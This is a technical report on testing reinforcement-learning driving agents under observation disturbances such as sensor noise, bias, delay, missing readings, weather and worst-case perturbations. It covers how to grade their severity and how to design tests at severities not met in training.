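# Generalisation of reinforcement learning driving agents to severe observation disturbances

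## How a driving agent is trained and what it observes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. In driving, the program is a vehicle controller, called the *agent*. Many times a minute, it receives data about the road and responds with a command, such as a steering angle or an acceleration. The function it learns for turning data into commands is its *policy*. Most training takes place in simulators, where a crash does no harm and the data can be exact. On a real road, a sensor can drift, rain can cover a lens, or an attacker can alter a signal. An *observation disturbance* is any such change to the data the agent receives that leaves the road itself unchanged. This report covers how these agents drive when a disturbance is stronger than those they met in training, or of a different kind.

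### One task: an unprotected left turn

In an unprotected left turn, a car crosses oncoming traffic without a signal phase that stops that traffic. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a taxonomy of 21 driving behaviours, gives this turn the highest total safety load. The driver has to judge a gap between oncoming cars, watch two crosswalks for pedestrians and cyclists, follow the signal, settle right of way with oncoming cars that are also turning left, and keep the car stable through the turn.

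*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) both turn a simplified version of driving into a learning problem. The two studies come from the same university in Beijing, and their set-ups are nearly identical.

The *observation*, what the agent receives at each time step, is a list of 26 numbers. Two give the speed and heading of the agent's own car. The other 24 describe the nearest car within 200 m in each of six directions, with four numbers per car for its distance, bearing, speed and direction of travel. The list does not include pedestrians or signal phases, so the task is much narrower than the turn in the taxonomy.

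The *action* is a single number, an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². The agent decides when and how fast to go, and does not steer.

The *reward* at each step is

r = v / 15 − c,

where v is the car's speed in m/s, 15 m/s is the top speed, and c is 1 if the car collides and 0 otherwise. At 12 m/s the agent collects 0.8 per step, and the step in which it crashes at that speed brings −0.2.

An *episode* is one attempt at the turn, at most 30 steps long. It counts as a success if the car reaches the target lane without a collision.

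Training starts with a policy network whose weights are arbitrary, so the accelerations it chooses are close to random. Fan and colleagues run 3,000 episodes, and at each step the program stores the agent's observation, its action, the reward that followed and the next observation. From these records a second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation. The program then adjusts the policy's weights to favour actions that the critic rates higher. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.99, so later rewards count slightly less than early ones. The agent isn't told how wide a safe gap is and learns this from collisions.

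Methods of this sort are *model-free*, meaning that the agent learns which actions tend to earn reward without learning an explicit model of how traffic will evolve. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) reviewed about 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator and found model-free methods in more than 80% of them. Later sections refer repeatedly to three of these methods, DQN, PPO and SAC. DQN scores a fixed set of actions and takes the best, while PPO and SAC both train a policy together with a critic.

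### The true state and the observation

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the *Markov decision process*. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the world;
- A, the set of actions;
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s;
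- R, the reward function;
- p, the distribution of starting states.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Training aims to find a policy π(a | s) that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

This description gives the agent the full state, which no car has. A *partially observable* Markov decision process therefore adds a set O of observations and a function that produces an observation from the state. The policy sees only the observation. In the left turn, the state includes every car at the junction, but the list of 26 numbers leaves out the car hidden behind a van and the seventh-nearest car.

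A single observation may fit several states, so earlier observations also carry information. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships* (2020) therefore writes the policy as π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t), a function of the whole history. An agent with memory can keep track of a car that drops out of view for half a second. The left-turn agents have no memory, so they cannot account for a car that is missing from the current list.

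The place where a disturbance enters is now easy to mark. Fan and colleagues write the altered observation as o′ = o + δ, where δ is the disturbance, and one time step runs as follows:

1. The road is in true state s, which gives the clean observation o.
2. The disturbance turns o into o′.
3. The policy chooses an action from o′.
4. The road moves to its next state according to s and that action.

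The disturbance does not change the other cars or the rule for collisions. If an oncoming car is 20 m away and the agent receives 26 m, whether they collide still depends on the true distance. The disturbance can cause harm only through step 3, so it does not affect a policy that chooses the same action for o and o′.

Papers do not always distinguish the agent's observation from the state of the road. Wei and colleagues use the letter s for the 26-number list and speak of a perturbed state, although only the list changes and the cars do not move. Other work changes the road itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, lists sensor noise, blocked cameras and unfamiliar behaviour by other drivers as reasons to want a robust driving policy. Only the first two are observation disturbances, and a good result with unfamiliar drivers does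 not show that a policy can handle them.

### Agents that read a list and agents that read a sensor

Driving agents fall into two broad kinds. Some, like the left-turn agent, read a short list of positions and speeds. Others read camera images or data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distances to many points around the car. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, find that lists are often enough for simple tasks such as following a car or keeping a lane. Designers use sensor data for crowded scenes that are hard to reduce to a few numbers, but this makes learning slower and less stable.

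One network that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) trained in *CARLA* takes an image of 200 by 88 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that is 52,800 numbers, compared with 26 for the smaller input.

For an agent that reads a list, a disturbance is a wrong or missing entry, such as a distance that is 3 m too long, a speed from half a second ago, or a car that has dropped out. Each entry has a physical unit, so a tester can state the error in metres or metres per second. A simulator builds the list from exact positions, but in a real car, detection and tracking software would have to compute it from sensor data. The errors a tester adds to the list stand in for that software's mistakes.

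Fog or glare changes thousands of pixel values at once in a camera agent's image. No pixel value directly measures distance, so the policy has to infer from the image that a car is there and how far away it is, even when the image is disturbed. For a LiDAR agent, a disturbance removes points, displaces them or adds spurious ones.

Small errors in a list are therefore a milder disturbance than a failing camera. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also built a driver with separate perception and planning modules, and found that its performance was bimodal, in that the system worked when perception did and failed completely otherwise. For an agent that reads a list of cars, such a failure would mean that a real car is missing from the list or a nonexistent one is on it. Adding half a metre of noise to every entry does not simulate this.

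Li and colleagues caution that learning is more sensitive to observation noise when the agent controls steering and acceleration directly, since a small change in the input can cause a large change in the command. Noise can alter the output in fewer ways if the agent only chooses between "wait" and "go", though each of its rare errors is an entire wrong manoeuvre. This is a judgement based on the many designs covered in their survey, not on measurements.

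### The simulators

CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving, built on a video-game engine, that generates camera, LiDAR and radar data for a car and logs every collision and lane departure. SUMO simulates vehicles moving along a network of lanes. It produces no camera images and suits agents that take lists as input. Racing simulators such as TORCS put the car on a closed track. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that TORCS has no intersections, cross traffic, pedestrians or traffic rules.

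### How a small error grows

In a *closed-loop test*, the agent's actions change what it observes next. An *open-loop test* feeds the agent recorded observations and compares its answers with a reference, so a wrong answer doesn't affect later observations. An observation error that looks harmless in an open-loop test can cause a crash in a closed-loop test.

A car travelling at 10 m/s whose agent acts ten times a second covers 1 m per step. If its heading sensor reads 1° too far to the right, the agent steers until the reading is zero, which leaves the car pointing 1° to the left of the lane. The car then drifts sideways by 1 m × sin 1°, or about 1.75 cm, per step, which adds up to 1.75 m after 100 steps (ten seconds). In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide has 85 cm to spare on each side, so it crosses the marking at about step 49.

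A persistent error pushes the agent much further off course than a random one of equal size, and a second, accurate reading can limit the drift. If the error in the example keeps its typical size of 1° but is drawn afresh at every step, left and right errors largely cancel, and the typical offset after 100 steps is ten times 1.7 cm, or about 17 cm. If the error stays constant but the agent also reads its position in the lane correctly, and aims 5° back towards the centre for every metre of offset, the drift stops at 20 cm, where the correction equals the error.

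In the left turn, the error is in how far the car has moved along its path. If a disturbance makes the agent accelerate by 0.5 m/s² more than it otherwise would, the car is 25 cm too far forward after one second and 4 m after four, because the error grows with the square of time. Four metres is about a car's length, and enough to put the car in front of oncoming traffic.

Fan and colleagues recorded something close to this. They used a second trained network to choose disturbances intended to cause a crash, and followed five driving agents through the same episode. Four collided at around steps 15 to 20, while crossing the junction, after several steps in which the shift in the agent's action had no visible effect. This was one episode with one random seed, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often such collisions occur.

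### Learning by trial and learning by imitation

Many published driving systems learn by imitation. Engineers record an expert driver and train a network to reproduce the expert's action from the observation, without rewards or trial and error. When the network drives, its own actions lead it into situations that differ from those in the expert's recordings, a mismatch known as *covariate shift*.

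Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider an imitator that errs with probability p per step in the situations the expert encounters. Over T steps on its own, it can make as many as T²p mistakes. With p = 1% and T = 30, that bound is 9 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.3 if errors stayed isolated. In some problems the number of extra mistakes does grow with the square of T, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar observations, which lead to further mistakes. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive, has the expert label the situations it reaches, and retrains the learner on all the data collected so far. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the growth becomes linear in T.

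Recent systems still plan well on recorded frames but often fail in closed loop. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading driving models at junctions. On single frames from recorded drives, four models planned the turn successfully in 86–95% of cases. In closed loop, the same four completed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on model and simulator, even under a more lenient rule. The team then rotated the car by 4° at the junction entry, on turns that three of the models normally pass. One model failed 3 of 17 turns, another 5 of 27 and the third 14 of 44, each on one side only. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm caused 1 failure in 176 runs. These tests moved the car and left its sensors alone, so they do not measure tolerance to observation disturbances. They do show that a 4° heading error can make a turn fail, and a disturbed observation can easily produce an error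 of that size.

A reinforcement-learning agent gathers its training data by driving, so it has experienced the results of its own mistakes and received some reward for recovering from them. This is a reason to expect its errors to compound less than an imitation-trained driver's under familiar conditions. However, a disturbance that was absent from training can push the agent into situations as unfamiliar to it as those an imitation-trained driver faces. Results on imitation-trained drivers may therefore underestimate or overestimate how well a reinforcement-learning agent performs, and only testing that agent can show which.

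Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared imitation learning and reinforcement learning in CARLA, training the imitator on 14 hours of human driving and the reinforcement learner on the equivalent of 12 days of driving. When navigating empty streets in the training town, the imitator reached its goal in 86% of episodes and the reinforcement learner in 14%. But the imitator's training included added noise, altered images and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), while the reinforcement learner's did not, so the result is weak evidence about whether imitation works better than trial and error. The comparison is also old, and Li and colleagues cite a later reinforcement-learning planner that beat both imitation-based and rule-based planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving data. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) still lists hand-made rewards, unstable tuning and the gap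 between simulator and road as weaknesses of reinforcement learning.

### Robustness and generalisation

*Robustness* here means that an agent's performance falls little when a disturbance is present. *Generalisation* means that it falls little under conditions absent from training. Suppose an agent trained with position errors of up to 1 m succeeds in 95% of left turns with exact observations and 93% with errors of 1 m. It is robust to that disturbance, but the 93% does not measure generalisation, because the agent trained with errors of that size. If its success rate drops to 60% at 3 m, an error it never met in training, it has failed to generalise. Many papers report performance under disturbances used in training and describe the agent as robust without qualification. Kirk and colleagues treat robust reinforcement learning, which trains against the worst case, as a sub-problem of generalisation,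 so a reader cannot tell from these terms alone which quantity a study measured.

The usual measure is the *generalisation gap*, the difference between performance in training and test conditions. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only alongside the test score, because an agent that performs at chance everywhere has a gap of zero. On the hardest task in the CARLA experiment, navigation among cars and pedestrians, the reinforcement learner had a gap of only 5 points when moved to an unfamiliar town, compared with 45 for the imitator, but it performed far worse in both towns, falling from 7% to 2% while the imitator fell from 83% to 38%.

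## Choosing the disturbances and grading their severity

To measure a generalisation gap, a tester must first decide which conditions to change between training and test, and by how much. Driving studies change many conditions, from the noise in distance readings to the behaviour of other drivers.

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, provide a useful way to sort these changes. Their software adds disruptions to more than 60 simulated control tasks, and the user defines each test by three choices:

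- Which signal to disrupt. An observation disruptor alters what the agent receives, an action disruptor alters its command before the machine carries it out, and an environment disruptor alters the world.
- In what mode. Random noise and adversarial disturbance can apply to any signal. An environment disruptor can also change the robot's own body, such as the length of its torso, or its surroundings, such as the wind.
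- How often. The disruption can occur at every step, once per episode, or at fixed or random intervals, and it can be present during training or only during testing.

The tasks are mostly walking robots and robot arms, with one car-racing game, so the scores are weak evidence of how agents would drive in traffic. Two results still matter for designing a driving test. Standard algorithms lost performance faster when noise appeared only in testing than when it was also present in training. In another test, disturbances every 100 steps did more damage than disturbances every 500 steps, so severity should be reported together with frequency. Wei and colleagues limited the number of disturbed steps, arguing that real disturbances are infrequent.

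The observation disruptor in this scheme can also falsify the reward. A driving agent normally uses its reward only while it learns, so a false reward can spoil training but doesn't affect tests of the finished policy.

### Changes to the observation

Seven kinds of observation disturbance cover most of what testers use.

| Disturbance | What the agent receives | Natural measure of severity |
|---|---|---|
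| Random noise | Each reading plus a fresh random error | Standard deviation in m, m/s or degrees |
| Constant bias | Each reading plus the same error throughout | Offset in the same units |
| Delay | A correct reading from an earlier moment | Milliseconds |
| Missing readings | A gap, or a filler value | Share of readings lost and length of each gap |
| Image corruption | A blurred, noisy, compressed or partly covered image | Blur width, or share of pixels covered |
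| Weather and light | An image or point cloud altered by fog, rain, snow, glare or darkness | Visibility in metres, rainfall, brightness |
| Worst-case disturbance | The error that does most harm within a fixed bound | The bound ε and the number of disturbed steps |

Random noise and constant bias need separate tests, as the heading sensor example showed. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026), a study of a robot hand, trained policies with random position noise of 1 cm standard deviation. It then tested them with stronger random noise and, separately, with random noise plus an offset that stayed constant for the whole episode. With random noise of 3 cm, performance stayed above 60% on both tasks. On a task with a syringe, however, the larger offsets pushed performance below that of a policy that received no position estimate and relied on the hand's joint sensors. A robot hand is very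 different from a car, but the result shows that a policy can perform worse with a biased reading than with no reading.

The harm from a delay depends on how fast things move. In a reading that is 500 ms old, an oncoming car travelling at 15 m/s appears 7.5 m from its true position, while a parked car appears in the right place. A 500 ms delay is therefore a mild disturbance in a car park and a severe one at a busy junction.

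The effect of a missing reading depends heavily on what the program substitutes for it. If the program fills in a missing distance with zero, the input indicates a car touching the agent's bumper. If it fills in the maximum range, the input indicates an empty road, and if it repeats the last value, the loss becomes a delay. Two studies that each drop 5% of readings may therefore be running quite different tests. The effect also depends on whether the losses are scattered or consecutive. In a 20-second drive with ten readings a second, a 5% loss is ten readings. If they are scattered singly, a car at 15 m/s moves another 1.5 m during each gap, but if they are consecutive, the agent has no data for a full second, in which the car moves 15 m.

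The same condition can affect sensors differently. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies darkness, excess brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur to recorded camera images, each at three levels. It corrupts the matching LiDAR data by removing points, distorting shapes and adding stray points, but leaves the data unchanged for darkness because a laser scanner supplies its own light. Darkness at level 3 is therefore a strong disturbance for a camera agent but does not affect a LiDAR agent. The benchmark tests how vision-language models predict a trajectory from recorded data and does not include reinforcement-learning agents.

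### Changes to the world

A policy can also fail because the road, the traffic or the vehicle differs from training, even when every reading is exact.

A road can be new to a policy and still be easier than the one it was trained on. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), a study of an electric car, trained a PPO policy to follow an S-shaped track. The policy's typical distance from the path was 0.31 m on that track, but only 0.20 m and 0.19 m on two new tracks, because their bends were gentler. The sharpest bend on the training track had a radius of 9 m (a curvature of 0.11 per metre), while the sharpest on a further set of random tracks had a radius of about 12 m. In terms of curvature, all of the new tracks therefore tested interpolation. Testing extrapolation would need a tighter bend than any in training.

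Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, seem to have encountered that case. They trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested them in CARLA. In some tight turns the policy stopped halfway, although it had room to continue. The researchers suspect that such turns were outside its training experience.

The same study shows how much vehicle dynamics matter. In training, each simulated car had a hidden tyre-friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3, and hidden multipliers between 0.9 and 1.1 on its steering and acceleration. Without the variation in steering and acceleration, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. The policies received exact positions of other road users and exact map geometry in the test, so sensor error cannot explain the failure.

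Traffic density is easy to state as the number of vehicles in a given area. Sisask and colleagues, for example, placed 32 vehicles in a square 200 m across, plus up to 48 stationary ones near the roadside. An agent that observes a fixed-length list of vehicles also misses more of the traffic as density rises. The left-turn agent receives data on only six cars, however many are nearby.

Other drivers' behaviour is harder to grade. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested how far a policy depends on the drivers it trained with. They trained a PPO policy for 100 billion agent steps by self-play, with the same policy controlling all the cars in a scene. They then placed it among different kinds of traffic in two sets of 1,000 scenes from real driving records. Interactive1k contains scenes selected for crossing paths, close encounters and nearby cars, while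 Random1k is a random sample.

| Surrounding traffic | At-fault collisions, Interactive1k | Goal reached, Interactive1k | At-fault collisions, Random1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 96.9% | 0.3% |
| Aggressive learned drivers | 0.9% | 96.2% | 0.8% |
| Normal learned drivers | 3.4% | 88.8% | 1.0% |
| Rule-based drivers (IDM) | 4.0% | 80.2% | 1.4% |
| Imitators of human driving (SMART) | 4.6% | 81.5% | 1.7% |
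| Cautious learned drivers | 5.9% | 76.0% | 2.1% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 63.7% | 9.5% |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a standard formula that keeps a car in its lane and sets its acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. The policy caused 40 collisions in 1,000 interactive scenes among IDM drivers, compared with 5 among copies of itself. At checkpoints throughout training, its collision rate among IDM drivers remained about ten times the rate among copies of itself, with no steady improvement.

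The benchmark gives some evidence that IDM traffic is not simply harder for everyone. A rule-based planner caused collisions in almost the same share of interactive scenes with self-play cars (1.5%) as with IDM cars (1.7%). However, it reached its goal in only 21% and 15% of the scenes, respectively, so it entered fewer of the situations in which collisions happen. The 21.2% for replayed recordings needs more caution because replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does, so some of those collisions would not occur with drivers who brake.

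The order of the rows shows that grading severity by intuition can mislead, since cautious drivers caused the policy more trouble than aggressive ones. This is likely because the aggressive drivers resembled the policy's training partners, as both were trained with a small collision penalty and no penalty for discomfort. If so, difficulty depends on how far the drivers' behaviour is from what the policy met in training, and a label such as "aggressive" is a poor guide to that distance.

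### One change at a time

All the agents in that benchmark receive exact positions. Suppose a tester puts the self-play policy among IDM drivers, adds position noise and counts collisions in 6% of scenes. The noise has added two percentage points to the 4.0% collision rate among the same drivers without noise. Comparing the 6% with the 0.5% rate from training conditions would overstate the effect of the noise, because the difference would also include the effect of changing the traffic. Clean performance must therefore be measured with the same roads, traffic and vehicle as the disturbed runs.

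*Energy-Aware Path Following* tests a single policy, changing one condition at a time. The typical distance from the path was 0.314 m in the standard set-up, 0.311 m on a road with slopes of up to 3°, 0.473 m with a vehicle model that includes tyre slip, and 1.55 m with strong observation noise. This policy is more sensitive to that level of noise than to those changes in the road and the car, which a single test with all three changes could not have shown.

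Rain belongs to both groups because it blurs the image and reduces tyre grip. The shortest braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ the friction coefficient and g = 9.81 m/s². At 15 m/s, a car needs 16.4 m to stop with μ = 0.7, and 28.7 m with μ = 0.4. A simulator that only draws rain on the image leaves out the extra 12 m or so, so a good result in it does not show that the agent can drive in rain.

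Four runs separate rain's effect on the image from its effect on grip: clear and dry, rain in the image only, low grip only, and both together. Suppose the collision rates are 2%, 6%, 5% and 20%. Rain in the image alone adds four points and low grip alone adds three, so if the effects were additive, the combined rate would be 9%. The other 11 points come from the combination, since an agent can still stop in time if it notices a stopped car late or if the road is wet, but may not if both happen.

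Testing every combination is infeasible. Seven observation disturbances and four changes to the world, each at five levels, give 55 conditions when tested one at a time, but combining all eleven at every level gives 5¹¹, or almost 49 million. A tester can instead combine the few that occur together on real roads, such as rain with drops on the lens, or low light with motion blur.

### Scales for severity

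Physical units are the easiest severity scale to check against a real sensor. An error of 0.5 m or a delay of 200 ms means the same in every simulator, though its effect depends on the cars' speed and spacing.

Some studies instead state noise as a percentage of each variable's usual spread. *REINS* (2026), a paper on a trajectory planner that does not use reinforcement learning, adds noise equal to 2.5%, 5% and 10% of each variable's standard deviation. The same percentage can then apply to variables with different units, but the amount of noise it represents depends on the traffic. If speeds have a standard deviation of 6 m/s on a motorway and 1 m/s in a queue, 10% noise is 0.6 m/s on the motorway and 0.1 m/s in the queue.

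The severity of covered lenses, missing LiDAR points and dropped frames can be graded by the share of data lost, but the effect also depends on which data are lost. A patch over 10% of an image may cover sky or the only pedestrian, so a tester also has to state where the patch lies or vary its position at random over many runs.

Normalised bounds are common in work on worst-case disturbances, and they are the hardest to read. Before an observation enters the network, the program usually rescales every component to a common range, such as 0 to 1. The bound ε limits the change on that rescaled range. To convert it back,

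Δx = ε × (x_max − x_min) / (b − a),

where x_min and x_max are the physical limits of the component, and a and b are the limits of the rescaled range.

Fan and colleagues, for example, test the left-turn agent with random noise at ε = 0.05. The calculation here assumes that the program rescales distances from 0 to 200 m (the radius within which the agent observes other cars), speeds from 0 to 15 m/s (the top speed in the reward formula), and angles from −180° to 180°. Different ranges would change every result below.

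| Component | Error at ε = 0.05, rescaled to 0…1 | Error at ε = 0.05, rescaled to −1…1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 10 m | 5 m |
| Speed | 0.75 m/s | 0.375 m/s |
| Angle | 18° | 9° |

In the middle column, the distance error is 0.05 × (200 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 10 m. An oncoming car at 15 m/s covers that in two-thirds of a second, which can decide whether a gap is safe. The speed error is much milder, since misjudging a car's speed by 0.75 m/s makes the agent's prediction of its position three seconds ahead wrong by 2.25 m. An angle error of 18° shifts the perceived position of a car 40 m away by about 12 m. The same value of ε therefore produces a large error in position and a small one in speed, and a single sensor's errors need not follow that pattern.

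The severity of a disturbance also depends on the shape of its bound. Fan and colleagues draw their random noise from a sphere of radius 0.05. If the sphere is Euclidean, the squares of the changes to all 26 components add up to 0.05², so the typical change to one component is only 0.05/√26, or about 0.01. On the 0-to-1 scale, this corresponds to 2 m for distances and 0.15 m/s for speeds. If the limit instead applies to each component separately, every distance can be wrong by 10 m at once.

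Some programs do not rescale at all. *Robust RL with LLM-Driven Data Synthesis and Policy Adaptation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses a highway simulator with normalisation switched off, so the network receives positions in metres and a bound of 0.05 would mean 5 cm. The same bound can mean 5 cm or 10 m, depending on the scaling. That simulator's list also has an entry for whether a car is present, 1 for yes and 0 for no. A change of 0.05 cannot turn a 1 into a 0, so a test with this bound never makes a car disappear from the list.

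The severity of LiDAR noise also depends on how the simulator scales distances. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) tests agents on 500 recorded traffic scenes at each noise level, including σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1. A σ of 0.1 corresponds to 5 m if the simulator divides distances by a range of 50 m, but only 10 cm if it leaves them in metres.

Bounds on image disturbances can't be expressed in metres. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) trains highway agents with bounds of 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255, which are one to three brightness levels on the usual 256-level scale, a change a person would hardly notice. These bounds are meant for disturbances chosen to mislead the policy, and an agent that withstands them may still fail in ordinary fog, which changes pixels by far more.

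### Why equal levels are not equally hard

Numbered severity levels avoid units. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies 12 kinds of camera corruption at five levels to ten clips of real driving in Michigan, each about four seconds long. The levels correspond to severity values of 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, so level 5 is more than nine times as strong as level 1 on the generator's own scale.

Each clip has two image-health scores between 0 and 1. The first falls with each increase in severity for all 12 corruptions, but this is not an independent check of the grading, because the dataset's software uses the severity setting to compute the score. A baseline neural network computes the second from the video frames alone, and this score fell steadily as severity increased for 6 of the 12 corruptions.

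| Corruption | Predicted health, level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Steady fall over all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.028 | Yes |
| Motion blur | 0.229 | 0.135 | 0.041 | Yes |
| Underexposure | 0.353 | 0.208 | 0.059 | Yes |
| Low light | 0.426 | 0.460 | 0.171 | No |
| JPEG compression | 0.372 | 0.386 | 0.333 | No |
| Sensor noise | 0.388 | 0.522 | 0.457 | No |

By this measure, the mildest fog is much worse than the strongest JPEG compression. The heaviest sensor noise even scores above the average clean clip, at 0.457 against 0.380. A table that averages "level 3" results over all corruptions therefore mixes conditions of very different severity.

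However, the baseline network's predictions correlate only weakly with the computed score (r = 0.339), and it gave one clean night-time clip 0.149, lower than many corrupted clips. It also measures image quality, and the clips are recordings, so nobody can test a driving policy on them in closed loop. The table is therefore weak evidence about which corruption is most dangerous to drive in, though it is good evidence against treating level numbers as a common scale.

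Percentages have the same weakness. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) trained and tested a simulated robot that navigates by 64 LiDAR readings. One set of runs added random noise to the readings, and another replaced the chosen action with a random one at a given probability. At matched levels, the random actions reduced performance more. Noise at 5% slightly alters every reading, while a 5% chance of a random action occasionally overrides the robot's choice entirely.

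Driving results offer a better common scale for severity. In *REINS*, the planner's collision rate on a simulated highway was 5.67% without noise, 6.51% with noise at 5% of the standard deviation, and 8.14% at 10%. Dropping 5% of frames gave 6.88%, which by linear interpolation is about as harmful as 6% noise. The strongest competing planner collided far more often, at 15.42% with 5% noise, 19.87% with 10% noise and 16.50% with dropped frames, but the same calculation also gives about 6%. The two planners may agree by chance, but the method is sound. A tester can run one fixed reference agent, find the level of each disturbance that lowers its success rate by, say, ten percentage points, and compare other agents at those levels. The levels are then equally hard for the reference agent, though not necessarily for an agent that relies on other cues.

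### What should count as severe

A disturbance should count as severe if its level matches a measured real condition near the worst a car encounters, or a stated loss of information. Exceeding the training noise is not enough, because an agent trained with 1 cm errors is already extrapolating at 3 cm, and a 3 cm error is not severe in ordinary driving.

*Energy-Aware Path Following* compares its noise levels with real sensor errors, but the comparison needs care. The policy was trained with noise of σ = 0.02 on the normalised observation. Its typical distance from the path was 0.37 m at that level and 1.55 m at σ = 0.05. According to the paper, the sharp decline comes beyond σ = 0.05, where the noise exceeds that of typical hardware. But the error at 0.05 is already more than four times that at 0.02, and the paper's figure for satellite positioning accuracy, 0.1 to 0.2 m, corresponds to σ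 ≈ 0.036. That lies between the two tested levels, so the decline may begin within the range of a normal sensor. The paper also converts a heading sensor error of 1° to 3° into σ ≈ 0.006 to 0.017, which implies a scale of 180°. At σ = 0.05 the heading noise would then be 9°, three times the upper figure. If all components receive the same σ, the test is close to realistic in position but far too harsh in heading, and the result does not show which of them made the policy fail. Setting a separate noise level for each sensor, based on its data sheet or on recordings in bad conditions, would resolve this.

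When a loss of sensor data isn't covered by a data sheet, a tester can state what the agent no longer receives, such as 40% of the pixels, every second LiDAR point, or all data on oncoming cars for one second. An agent trained without the affected sensor is then a useful reference, as the policy without position estimates was for the robot hand. If the disturbed agent drives only as well as this reference agent, the sensor is no longer helping it, and if it drives worse, it would be safer ignoring the sensor.

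## Setting up a test on severities the agent has not met

A severity is new if the agent did not meet it in training, so the tester first identifies the range of severities used in training. The tester then chooses the test severities before running anything, because anyone who chooses them afterwards can usually find a level that makes a given agent look good.

### Writing down the training range

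For each kind of disturbance, the record should give the lowest and highest severity used in training, how the program drew values between them, and how often it applied the disturbance. It should also list the kinds that training left out. An entry for a left-turn agent might read: "Random position noise, standard deviation drawn uniformly from 0 to 2 m at the start of each episode, new error drawn at every step. No bias, delay or missing cars." Engineers often apply random crops or brightness shifts to the training images, and the record should include these too.

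The test and the record must use the same quantity to measure severity. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, and with a standard deviation of 1 m, about one error in 370 exceeds 3 m. The left-turn agent reads six distances at each of up to 30 steps, so it meets an error that large about once every two episodes. After 3,000 episodes, it has seen many single errors of 3 m, but never an episode in which errors of 3 m are typical. A test with a standard deviation of 3 m therefore still requires an agent trained at 1 m to extrapolate.

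### Severity as a context

Kirk and colleagues describe a family of related environments as a *contextual Markov decision process*. It adds a context c to the usual five parts. The context keeps one value for a whole episode, and each value picks out one environment, M_c. In the general form, c can affect the starting states, the transitions, the reward and the observation. For an observation disturbance, c is the severity and enters only the function that produces the observation from the state:

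o = φ(s, c).

M₀ is then the clean left turn, and M₂ is the same turn with 2 m of noise added and the traffic and collision rule unchanged. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) instead uses the formalism for changes to the world, with a context that sets a physical property such as gravity or friction. The agent in that study never observes the context, and a driving agent usually doesn't either, since few sensors report their own error.

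Training draws c from a set C_train and testing draws it from a set C_test.

Suppose C_train contains the severities 0, 1 and 2 m. Tests at 0.5 or 1.5 m measure interpolation, and a test at 3 m measures extrapolation. If training instead draws from the whole range from 0 to 2 m, no severity in that range is strictly new. To measure interpolation, the tester must then leave a gap in the training range, for example by training on 0 to 0.8 m and 1.2 to 2 m and testing at 1 m.

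An agent might train with two disturbances, noise of up to 2 m in some episodes and a delay of up to 300 ms in others, but never both at once. A test with 1 m of noise and a 100 ms delay then combines values that the agent has met only separately, which Kirk and colleagues call *combinatorial interpolation*. A test with 3 m of noise and no delay extrapolates along one scale, and a test with 3 m and 500 ms extrapolates along both. Kirk and colleagues expect difficulty to rise in roughly that order. They rank a new category with no place on an ordered scale, such as a kind of disturbance absent from training, as the hardest case.

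*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) defines interpolation and extrapolation differently. An agent interpolates when it copes with situations that it could reach but that its own policy avoids, and extrapolates when it copes with situations that no policy could reach from the start. These definitions suit an outsider who has the simulator but no training records. They do not refer to severity, so evidence that an agent extrapolates in this sense does not show that it copes with severities it has not met.

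### Choosing the test points

If an agent trains on severities from 0 to 2 m, with values around 1 m left out, a reasonable set of test points is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 m. The 2 m test matters because an agent that fails there has not learned its training task, so its failure at 4 m is little evidence about generalisation. At least two points should lie beyond the training range, since performance can collapse between one level and the next. The highest should match the worst real condition that the tester has measured or can justify.

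Simulators generate traffic from a random seed, and an agent can memorise the scenes it trained on, so the tester should use seeds absent from training. The tester should also use the same seeds at every severity, so that only the disturbance changes from one severity to the next.

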